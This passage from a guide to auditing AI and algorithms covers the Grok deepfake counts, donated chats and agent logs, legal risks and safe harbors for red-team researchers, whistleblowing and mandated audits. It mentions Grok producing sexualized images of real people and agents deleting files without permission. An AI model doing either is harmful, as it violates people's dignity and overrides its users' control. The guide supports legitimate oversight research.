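When a frontier model posts its outputs publicly, an auditor can collect them much as The Markup collected PredPol's. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X had xAI's chatbot Grok alter photos of real people to show them in bikinis or sexual poses. Grok posted the results on X, where researchers could count them.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok posted over 11 days. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) reports that the group used AI to help classify the sample. The group counted 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualized, which implies about 3 million overall, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The New York Times (2026) estimated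 more conservatively that at least 1.8 million of 4.4 million images posted in nine days were sexualized images of women. The two estimates are compatible because the campaign group also counted images of men and children and covered a longer period.

With a random sample of 20,000, the margin of error on the 65% is about 0.7 percentage points, or roughly 30,000 images. Misclassification could matter more, since wrongly flagging one in 20 of the harmless images would add more than 80,000 to the total. The group's estimate of 23,000 sexualized images of children is less precise because it corresponds to only about 100 images in the sample. Its margin of error is around 20%, even if every judgment about age was correct.

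These counts don't show how often Grok refused a request, and an image alone can't show whether the person in it consented. They also cover only what Grok posted on X. The company restricted the feature there on January 14, but Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* says the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed people in photos. An auditor who kept counting posts on X might have concluded that the problem was over.

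### Private chats and agent logs

Most chatbot conversations are private and can't be scraped, so auditors depend on users to hand them over. ChatGPT users can export their history, which makes donation technically easy. Auditors can also collect new conversations with consent. The WildChat project offered free use of ChatGPT to people who agreed to let researchers publish their chats, and collected about a million. Its users came through a website popular with software developers, so they were not typical of the public.

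Donors are also likely to withhold the conversations an auditor most needs, such as those about suicide, sex or crime. Suppose a model gives harmful advice in one conversation in 10,000. If 1,000 people each donated 300 conversations, the auditor could expect about 30 to contain harmful advice, possibly from only a few donors. If those donors removed these conversations before donating, the model would look safe.

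Privacy is harder to protect in donated chat histories than it was in Citizen Browser, whose software could look for names and comments in known parts of a page. A chat about a divorce may identify both spouses without naming either. An exported history may lack details an auditor needs, such as which model was used or what the chatbot had stored from earlier conversations. Requests under data protection law might fill some of these gaps, as they did for Uber drivers.

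Some users publish conversations through shareable links, which auditors can collect without asking for donations. But people tend to share answers that are funny, impressive or shocking, so auditors can't reliably use these conversations to estimate how often a model gives such answers.

When a model works as an agent, the log of its commands and results is better evidence of what it did than its own summary. A programmer could donate logs showing whether an agent deleted files without permission. But these logs may also contain passwords, customers' data or an employer's code, so the programmer may have no right to share them. Employers could donate logs themselves, but those that had an embarrassing failure might be the least willing.

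### When an audit looks like distillation

An auditor without donated chats can send a model many realistic requests, but this can look like distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. AI companies restrict the use of their outputs to build competing models, and they try to detect and block large-scale copying. They have a real interest in preventing it, because in 2023 researchers trained a chatbot called Vicuna on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared publicly.

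An audit can easily reach that scale. Telling a 10% failure rate from a 15% one takes about 680 answers per group on each task, so comparing 20 groups of users on ten tasks takes about 136,000 answers. To the company, an auditor and someone copying its model may both look like a few accounts that send automated requests day and night and save every reply.

The content of the requests may differ, however. Someone copying a model generally wants varied questions and good answers, whereas a paired test sends nearly the same question hundreds of times with different names. An auditor could point this out when asking for an exemption, and could offer to limit the number of requests, promise not to train a model on the replies and let the company check that promise. If the company still refused, distillation would be a weak excuse. But asking also warns the company about the test, which an auditor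 working without its cooperation may want to avoid.

Without an exemption, the auditor should plan for the company to cut off access partway through. If the auditor randomizes the prompts in blocks, as AdFisher did with its browsers, an interruption leaves a smaller but still balanced sample.

Donated chats avoid the problem of bulk querying, because the conversations have already happened. Publishing them in full would still give a rival training material, as happened with Vicuna, and could expose the donors. An auditor can instead publish the counts and the rules for classifying conversations, and let other researchers check the transcripts on a secure computer.

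## Legal risks and protections for auditors and their sources

Auditors who use fake accounts, scraping or automated prompts often break the rules of the website or model they are testing. In the United States, they may then face claims under anti-hacking, contract or copyright law. Courts have narrowed the anti-hacking law considerably since 2018, so contract law is now the more likely basis for a lawsuit. A company can also close an auditor's account without going to court.

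### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal anti-hacking law, forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorization or in excess of it. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges, and Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that people who suffer certain kinds of damage can sue. The Justice Department and some platforms used to argue that violating a website's terms of service could violate the CFAA, which meant that an auditor who broke a hiring site's terms by inventing a job applicant might have committed a federal crime.

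Christian Sandvig, a co-author of the 2014 comparison of audit designs, sued the government over this reading in 2016 with other researchers and a media organization. They wanted to test housing and employment websites for discrimination. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2018) compared such tests to traditional paired testing for homes and jobs. At that stage the judge thought the law forbade creating fictitious accounts on employment sites, but let the researchers challenge that ban on free-speech grounds.

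In March 2020 the same judge ruled that merely violating a consumer website's terms is not a crime under the CFAA. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, the judge reasoned that the broader reading would have turned each website's terms into law and threatened constitutionally protected speech. But the researchers' lawyers acknowledge in ACLU of DC's *Sandvig v. Barr* that this was one judge's opinion. The ruling also concerned only criminal liability, and DisputeSoft, a consulting firm for software litigation, points out that website owners could still bring civil suits to enforce their terms.

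The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia had taken money to look up a license plate in a database that his job entitled him to use. The court held that this did not violate the CFAA. Under what it called a "gates-up-or-down" test, a person "exceeds authorized access" only by getting into parts of a computer that are off-limits to them.

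In a footnote, the court declined to decide whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts and policies can count too. The Knight First Amendment Institute's 2022 proposal to protect research on social media lists several questions this leaves open, such as whether auditors bypass a gate when they get around a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop bots), get around a limit on the number of requests, or open an account under a made-up name on a site that anyone can join. Auditors may do all three in a sock-puppet audit.

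Collecting public web pages carries less legal risk. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* that scraping publicly available data is not access without authorization. hiQ had collected profiles that anyone could view without logging in. The ruling helps auditors of websites more than auditors of chatbots, since most frontier models require an account.

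In August 2026, the same court ruled on an AI agent that Perplexity, an AI search company, offered for shopping on Amazon. The court lifted an order against Perplexity because Amazon's CFAA claim was unlikely to succeed: in its view, Perplexity had not itself "accessed" Amazon's computers (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) cautions that agents with more autonomy, or more direct contact with a site's servers, could still lead to liability. By analogy, software that runs in volunteers' own browsers, as Citizen Browser did, may carry less risk than invented users on the auditor's server. However, the case did not involve research, so it gives auditors only limited support.

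In 2022, the Justice Department also adopted a policy that federal prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. The department added that creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites is not enough by itself for a federal charge. This covers much of what Sandvig wanted to do, but the department can withdraw the policy, and companies can still sue.

### Breach of contract

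hiQ won the argument about hacking and still lost the dispute. Later in 2022 the trial court found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment.

Critics of a company have a better defense when the company wants compensation for the criticism itself. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, for scraping posts in breach of its terms. The group had used the data to criticize X for leaving up what it considered disinformation, and X wanted to recover the advertising revenue it lost afterward. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024. The Knight First Amendment Institute and its allies had argued that companies shouldn't be able to use contract claims to recover damages for reputational harm, according to the institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp.'s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers*.

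They argued that X was avoiding defamation law. To win a US defamation case, a prominent company generally has to prove that a statement was false and that the speaker knew this or recklessly ignored the possibility. In a contract case, it needs to prove only that someone broke the terms and caused a loss, even if the whole report was true. X appealed to the Ninth Circuit, so an auditor should check the outcome of that case (No. 24-2643) before relying on the dismissal. The reasoning would also help less against a company that asked only for the scraping to stop.

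Many disputes never reach a judge. Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University ran the Ad Observatory, whose browser plug-in, Ad Observer, collected the ads that Facebook showed to volunteers. They found that tens of thousands of political ads were missing from Facebook's public library of such ads. In the fall of 2020 Facebook demanded that they stop, citing its ban on automated data collection. They refused, and in August 2021 Facebook suspended their accounts. This also cut off their access to two data sources that Facebook had been offering to researchers, the ad library's API and CrowdTangle (a tool for studying posts).

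Facebook said that it was protecting users' privacy and that its settlement with the FTC required this. The concern was reasonable, since Facebook had let the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica obtain millions of users' data. But the volunteers had agreed to take part, and the plug-in collected ads and limited, anonymous information about their targeting. An FTC official wrote to Facebook that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research.

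### Anti-circumvention law

Section 1201 of US copyright law forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. An auditor can violate it without copying anything illegally. Every three years the Library of Congress grants exemptions, one of which covers good-faith security research.

In the 2024 round, researchers asked for a further exemption for what they called trustworthiness research, which tests generative AI for problems such as bias. The Library refused that October, on the Copyright Office's advice. The office accepted that the research was valuable, but concluded that the obstacles came mainly from AI companies' control over their platforms, not from section 1201. It also doubted that many of the techniques counted as circumvention.

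The refusal therefore doesn't mean that writing prompts to get past a model's safeguards is illegal. An auditor who defeats a login system or gets around an account ban is in a weaker legal position. The current exemptions expire in October 2027, so researchers can ask again, but an exemption would not protect them from losing their accounts.

### How Europe differs

EU law is more lenient about broken terms of service. Under a 2013 directive on attacks against information systems, breaking such terms shouldn't be the sole basis for a criminal case. A 2019 copyright directive lets research organizations copy material to which they have lawful access for text and data mining, and contract terms that forbid this are unenforceable. Newsrooms and campaign groups get a weaker exception, which rights holders can opt out of. The UK Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act in 1990 without a public-interest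 defense.

Data protection law is a bigger concern for auditors in Europe than in the United States. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit based in Berlin, recruited about 1,500 volunteers to install a browser add-on that recorded their Instagram feeds. In 2021 Facebook, which owned Instagram, objected that the project broke its terms of service and EU data protection law, because a feed contains posts by people who never agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch replied that it deleted this data immediately, but it closed the project because it couldn't afford a legal fight with Facebook. The EU has since given some researchers a statutory right to data from large platforms.

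US companies can also sue US critics in European courts. X's foreign affiliates have sued Media Matters, a US media watchdog, in Ireland and elsewhere over a report on advertisements that appeared next to extremist content. A US court stopped the foreign suits based on a clause in X's terms about where disputes should be heard, but the Ninth Circuit reversed that order in December 2025. MLex's *X Corp. gets US injunction barring foreign suits against Media Matters reversed* (2025) explains that Media Matters had fought the Irish case for more than a year before raising the clause. An auditor who faces a foreign lawsuit should therefore check the company's terms for such a clause at once.

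### What AI companies' terms forbid

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the November 2025 terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's were the most detailed, followed by OpenAI's. Google's were vaguer and spread across several documents, which makes it hard to know which ones apply. The table matches some of the restrictions to the kinds of test an auditor might run.

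| Test | Relevant restriction | Providers with such a term |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get past a model's safeguards | Platform abuse | All five |
| Asking for hateful or violent material | Inciting violence or hatred | All five |
| Asking for advice on suicide or eating disorders | Harmful content | Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI |
| Asking for false news stories | Misinformation | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
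| Asking for sexual images | Sexually explicit content | Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google |
| Asking how to build a weapon | Weapons development | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Having a model score defendants | Criminal justice and surveillance | Anthropic, OpenAI |

Even if another provider's terms don't mention the same test, a general ban on illegal or abusive use may cover it. But not every such test breaks a ban. NPR, for example, asked whether a false story was true, which is different from spreading it.

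It is unclear whether AI companies' terms allow tests for discrimination. OpenAI bars users from classifying people by their personal traits or inferring their sensitive attributes. Keita and colleagues asked models to guess applicants' race from résumés, which resembles the banned activity, but the applicants were invented, so the test invaded nobody's privacy. OpenAI also requires human review of high-stakes employment decisions, but an audit involves no real decision to review. These are good arguments, but the company is the first to interpret its own terms and can close the account while the auditor is still making them.

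Davidson and colleagues conclude that the terms prohibit research on breaching safeguards, however important it is. They want companies to add a standard "Research Use" clause that permits genuine research with ethical oversight. Universities have committees that could provide such oversight, but many newsrooms and small non-profits don't, so who benefits would depend on the clause's wording. The study compared only the texts of the terms, so it doesn't show how often companies enforce them against researchers.

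### Safe harbors, legal and technical

Researchers first asked social media companies for a safe harbor, a promise or law that shields good-faith work. In 2018 the Knight Institute asked Facebook to change its terms to allow research accounts and automated data collection for public-interest projects that protected users' privacy. Facebook considered the idea for months, then refused, saying it couldn't tell good-faith uses from bad ones. In 2022 the institute proposed that Congress create the protection instead, for projects that respect users' privacy and don't disrupt the platform. It answered Facebook's objection by pointing to US health privacy law, which already separates legitimate medical research from other uses of patients' records.

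Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, adapted the idea to AI and asked the companies for two promises. Under a legal safe harbor, a company agrees not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbor, it agrees not to suspend their accounts for the research. An auditor needs both, because a company that has promised not to sue can still end an audit by suspending the auditor's account, and an auditor who keeps the account may still face legal threats.

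Account bans matter more for AI than they did for social media, because a model's answers aren't public. Midjourney, an image-generation company, repeatedly banned the film artist Reid Southen while he was testing whether its model reproduced scenes from copyrighted films. Longpre and colleagues, who include Southen, say that fear of such bans leads researchers to run milder tests and share findings only with close contacts. Their evidence comes from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

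Facebook's objection also applies to a technical safe harbor, since a company can't easily distinguish a researcher who asks how to make a bomb from someone who plans to build one. Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies either let trusted universities or non-profits approve researchers in advance, or explain each suspension and allow an appeal. Approval in advance would prevent more interruptions, but the company would then know which accounts belonged to auditors and could treat them differently. An appeals process keeps the test covert until the auditor has to appeal a suspension, so it better suits an audit done without the company's cooperation.

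#### HackerOne's wording and who offers it

HackerOne, which runs programs that reward people for reporting security flaws, has written a standard promise for AI companies to adopt, the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*. A company that adopts it exempts good-faith researchers from any terms that would interfere with their work. The company also agrees not to sue or report them, even if they bypass technical protections, and to confirm that their research was in good faith if somebody else takes legal action against them. The statement covers contract claims and the company's own claims under anti-hacking and anti-circumvention law.

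The statement covers research into an "unintended outcome" as well as security flaws, so it should include many tests for bias. It has three limits that matter to an auditor:

- The researcher must report the work to the company while its program is active, which may not suit a newsroom that wants to keep an investigation secret.
- The promise covers only systems that the company owns or controls. It gives no protection if the auditor tests a model through another firm's product.
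- It includes no explicit promise to keep the researcher's account open.

HackerOne's statement doesn't list the companies that have adopted it. By early 2024, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta had narrower promises of their own, all offering some legal protection for people who reported security flaws. OpenAI extended its promise to academic research on model safety after seeing a draft of Longpre and colleagues' proposal. Because these policies change and vary in scope, an auditor should read the developer's current one before starting and save a dated copy. The main points to check are whether it covers harmful or biased answers as well as software bugs, whether journalists qualify, who decides what counts as good faith, and whether it mentions account suspensions.

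### Protecting sources

Auditors sometimes depend on insiders for evidence that testing can't provide. Insiders usually take a bigger risk than auditors, and the law protects the two groups differently.

The United States has no federal shield law that lets journalists refuse to name a source, but most states have one. In 2006 a California appeals court applied that state's law when it ruled that Apple couldn't force news websites to reveal who had leaked its plans for an unreleased product. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Goodwin v. United Kingdom* (1996) that Britain had violated a journalist's freedom of expression by ordering him to identify the source of a company's leaked financial plans.

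It's less clear that an AI evaluator could claim the same protection. Academics have sometimes persuaded US courts to keep research sources confidential, but courts decide case by case, and a non-profit that tests models may not count as press. Evaluators who expect to receive leaks should get legal advice first or work with a news organization.

A shield law also protects only against a court forcing the reporter to reveal a source. The source's employer can still search its own email and computers and question its staff. An auditor protects a source better by never collecting the source's name, keeping no unnecessary records and avoiding contact through the employer's devices.

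### Whistleblower provisions in AI laws

US whistleblower laws mostly protect private-sector employees who report a crime or a violation of particular rules, but many dangers from frontier AI aren't illegal. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount his case in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* and argue that the law did little for him.

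California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, protects employees responsible for handling the most serious safety risks when they report that a developer has violated SB 53. It also protects them when they warn of a danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the danger breaks no law. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone with suitable authority inside the company, but not reports to an outside auditor or a journalist.

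The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would set a lower threshold by protecting employees who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or to public health or safety. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal employees have had protection on similar terms for decades, and that courts haven't required a catastrophe before someone may speak up. In June 2026 two senators proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The amendment would also cover contractors, which could matter to evaluators who work under contract to an AI company.

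The EU's AI Act applies the EU whistleblower directive to reports of violations of the act. The directive also protects people who go public under certain conditions, for instance when the authorities failed to act on an earlier report or the danger is imminent. An employee in Europe may therefore have legal protection for going to the press that SB 53 doesn't offer.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

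OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. METR had published a detailed report in late August.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct but didn't disclose the specific reasons for the dismissals or link them to METR. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or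 speaking out."

The researchers gave different accounts of their own cases. Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally, not in writing, that it dismissed him for the way he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company had accused her of opening an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff hadn't acted on her request to remove it. Balesni said the three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. In a joint letter on October 8, they denied leaking to the press or doing anything wrong in their dealings with METR. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to give outside auditors less access.

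According to a later report, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), OpenAI suspected the three fired researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) identifies the expert as Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. OpenAI reportedly checked the employees' personal phones and found that their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, were set to disappear. The three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

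Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak, because people also use them for private or candid conversations. But they leave the researchers with less proof of what they said. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its model designs, and the dismissals followed the arrest of one of its engineers on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room. By mid-October, the company hadn't made enough information public for an outsider to judge whether these three had broken its rules.

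In an October 29 letter to OpenAI, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives called the three fired researchers "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what information the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) treats the case as evidence that self-policing is dangerous. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, so isn't neutral, and the argument depends on the researchers' account of why OpenAI fired them.

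SB 53 probably wouldn't have protected the conversations with METR or Greenblatt, whatever they contained, because neither is on the law's list of recipients. An invited auditor can reduce the risk to a company contact by asking the company to put in writing what that person may share and through which channels. If the contact then wants to share anything outside those limits, the auditor should treat them as a confidential source and suggest they see a lawyer before sending it.

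## Access and audits required by law

A safe harbor only stops a company from punishing an auditor, but some laws require the company to hire an auditor or hand over data. How much the public learns depends on who picks the auditor, who decides what the audit covers, who reads the report and what happens to a company that refuses.

### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer in New York City that uses a covered hiring or promotion tool must hire an independent auditor every year, post the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool. The audit compares outcomes by gender, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, using a figure called the impact ratio:

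impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose a tool advances 200 of 500 white applicants (40%) and 90 of 300 Black applicants (30%). The impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75, which is below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer can post this result and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

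If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the city's rules replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a large gap among the highest scores. A tool might put half the men and half the women above the median but give men nearly all of the top scores. An employer that interviewed only the top 5% could then report equal rates for men and women, a ratio of 1.0, while interviewing very few women.

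#### How employers can opt out

The law's biggest weakness is that employers decide whether it covers them. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. If two employers lease the same résumé-scoring software, and one gives the score 60% of the weight and an interview 40% while the other does the reverse, only the first has to commission an audit. Outsiders can't see these weights.

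For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students posed as job seekers and checked the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The researchers don't accuse the other 373 employers of breaking the law, since some may not have used a hiring algorithm, may have judged theirs exempt, or may have commissioned an audit and kept it private. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the law required one.

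Nearly all the audits they found reported impact ratios above 0.8. That is weak evidence that the city's hiring software is fair, because employers with worse results had good reason not to post them. The fine for one continuing violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, whereas a published ratio of 0.6 could help applicants bring a much more expensive discrimination case. The number of published audits stayed low after the first few months. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for every audit available as of early November 2024, 16 months after the law took effect, and found 44.

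Enforcement depends on complaints, but applicants can't easily complain about software they don't know an employer is using. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller criticized how the city handled complaints and found that the city's own checks on employers were inaccurate.

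The city could fix part of this by requiring every employer that uses hiring software to declare it, including those that consider themselves exempt. It would still have trouble reaching the vendors. Most employers lease their software, and neither they nor their auditors can usually inspect the vendor's code or training data.

### Researcher access in the EU

Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), researchers choose their own question, but it must concern a "systemic risk" in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or damage to elections or public health. The article covers very large online platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

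The act reserves non-public data for "vetted researchers". According to *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024), these researchers must belong to a research organization and apply with a specific project. They must also be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data and publish their results free of charge. A newsroom therefore wouldn't normally qualify by itself, but it could work with a university that does.

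A researcher applies to a national regulator, and the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides. For many US companies that country is Ireland. If the regulator approves the project, it sends the request to the platform. The company then has 15 days to object, and can do so only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information. If it objects, it must propose another way to meet the researcher's need. A trade secrecy claim therefore leads to a negotiation over access, whereas US agencies often use such claims to end a records request.

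Researchers could not apply for non-public data until October 29, 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. A separate, older duty requires platforms to share public data with researchers, including those at non-profits that aren't research organizations. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for breaching this duty. X's terms had prohibited eligible researchers from scraping its public data.

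The act covers platforms and search engines, and a standalone chatbot is not clearly either. ChatGPT's search feature is the clearest candidate for designation. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for it in 2025, far above the threshold, and at the end of that year the Commission was still considering whether to designate it. A chatbot built into a designated platform, such as Grok on X, is easier to investigate because a researcher can include it in a request about the platform. Anyone planning a request can first check the Commission's current list of designated services.

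The DSA also requires each of these platforms to pay for a yearly independent audit. Terzis and colleagues warned that traditional audit firms would dominate this work, and that tight deadlines and layers of subcontractors would weaken the methods researchers had developed. They made this prediction before the audits had much of a record, but it applies equally to the newer audit laws for frontier AI.

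### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act provides the strongest legal basis now in force for outside testing of frontier models. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied to new releases since August 2, 2025, and older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) says these powers include requests for information, access to models and recalls. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

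A company can show that it complies with the EU AI Act by following the general-purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary. Under the code, independent evaluators must test a model with systemic risk before release, unless it is about as safe as one already assessed or the company has searched properly and found nobody qualified. After release, the company must give enough outside evaluators free access to the model's most advanced versions, including some with minimal safeguards.

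The code also bars the company from training on these evaluators' prompts without consent, and from taking legal or technical action against them for good-faith testing that follows its conditions. The company must normally let them publish within 30 business days. These protections are close to the safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed, but the company selects the evaluators under criteria it publishes, so an uninvited auditor would be unwise to rely on the protections.

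The code requires that evaluators get "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues note that this can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but the code doesn't spell out what any of these involves. The standard is partly circular, since current best practice is whatever companies already offer. If they all gave evaluators a week of black-box access, each could cite the others as evidence that a week was appropriate.

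A company can also decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025, or sign only part, as xAI did with the safety and security chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the act and show in another way that it does. The Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses access. The company doesn't choose who tests the model or what they investigate. In December 2026 these powers were only four months old, too new to judge how the office will use them.

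Companies that sign must give the AI Office their full safety framework and a report on each model with systemic risk, but they need to publish only summaries, and only when that helps to reduce risk.

### State laws in the US

California's SB 53 requires no audit. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a frontier model, they must also summarize their risk assessments and disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups New York's law with California's as laws under which developers assess their own risks and disclose what they did. Some companies promise more than either state requires. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*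 announces a plan to embed outside evaluators.

SB 53 still helps outside auditors because the published frameworks contain specific claims to test. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so evidence that a claim is false may interest the state attorney general as well as the press.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the act is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The audits don't begin until January 1, 2028. The developer hires and pays the auditor.

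The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version than the one the governor signed, bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other and bars fees that depend on the audit's result. Auditors get all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, but the developer can require them to read documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes. These restrictions protect secrets but make a detailed report harder to write and defend.

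The audit mainly checks whether the developer followed the act, including the framework the developer wrote for itself. A developer that promised little and kept its promises could therefore get a clean report. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which don't yet exist for frontier models.

Under the engrossed text, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted report, and state officials are also entitled only to the redacted version. If an unredacted copy or the auditor's working papers reach the state, they are exempt from freedom-of-information requests. An outsider checking the audit would have little information beyond the description of the auditor's methods.

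Two other states have focused first on auditors. Virginia's HB 797 directs a state commission to recommend how to license independent verification organizations (IVOs), which would check developers' safety practices, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that HB 797 imposes no requirements on developers. California's SB 813 sets up working groups to write standards for such organizations. Its companion, AB 1405, creates a registry of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Journalists and academics who test models in California may want to check how AB 1405 defines an audit, because a broad reading could affect work done without a developer's invitation.

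### The proposed FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in the U.S. House on July 23 as H.R. 9925. LegiScan still listed it as in committee in September.

The bill sets two levels of audit, based on a developer's finances over the preceding three years. A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending would have to hire a third party each year to check whether it had followed its own framework, much as in Illinois. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to retain an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would judge whether the framework and the company's safety measures were good enough, including for models used only inside the company, and would report at least every six months.

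The second kind of audit could catch a company that promised too little, but the standard is hard to apply. Under it, mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. No test of a model can measure that balance, so two competent verifiers could agree on everything the model can do and still disagree about the chance that someone will use it to kill thousands of people, or about how many deaths a medical advance would offset.

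Several provisions would make an IVO harder to pressure than an ordinary contractor:

- It must show that it is independent of the AI industry to get a license.
- It sends each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company can't negotiate changes first.
- It must describe any important limits on its access.
- It can lose its license if a model it verified proves inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the company failed to fix it.

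The company would still choose which licensed IVO to hire, so a strict one could lose business to a lenient one. The bill also shields IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except those over death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct. The Transparency Coalition compares AI auditors to accounting firms and cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's books. Under this bill, a careless IVO would face a much greater threat from the licensing office than from the courts.

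Officials could read the unredacted reports, which would again be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The public would get redacted copies, and officials could ask for a review of redactions that seemed too broad.

Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors want uniform national standards in place of a patchwork of state laws. If Congress acts, the effect on the Illinois audits will depend on the final wording. The engrossed Illinois text would accept compliance with a federal law that required equivalent audits.

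### The compute threshold

The three state laws and the federal bill define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations to train, according to Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. A company that has trained even one model above the threshold is still a frontier developer, but its duties to report on particular models wouldn't cover models below the threshold.

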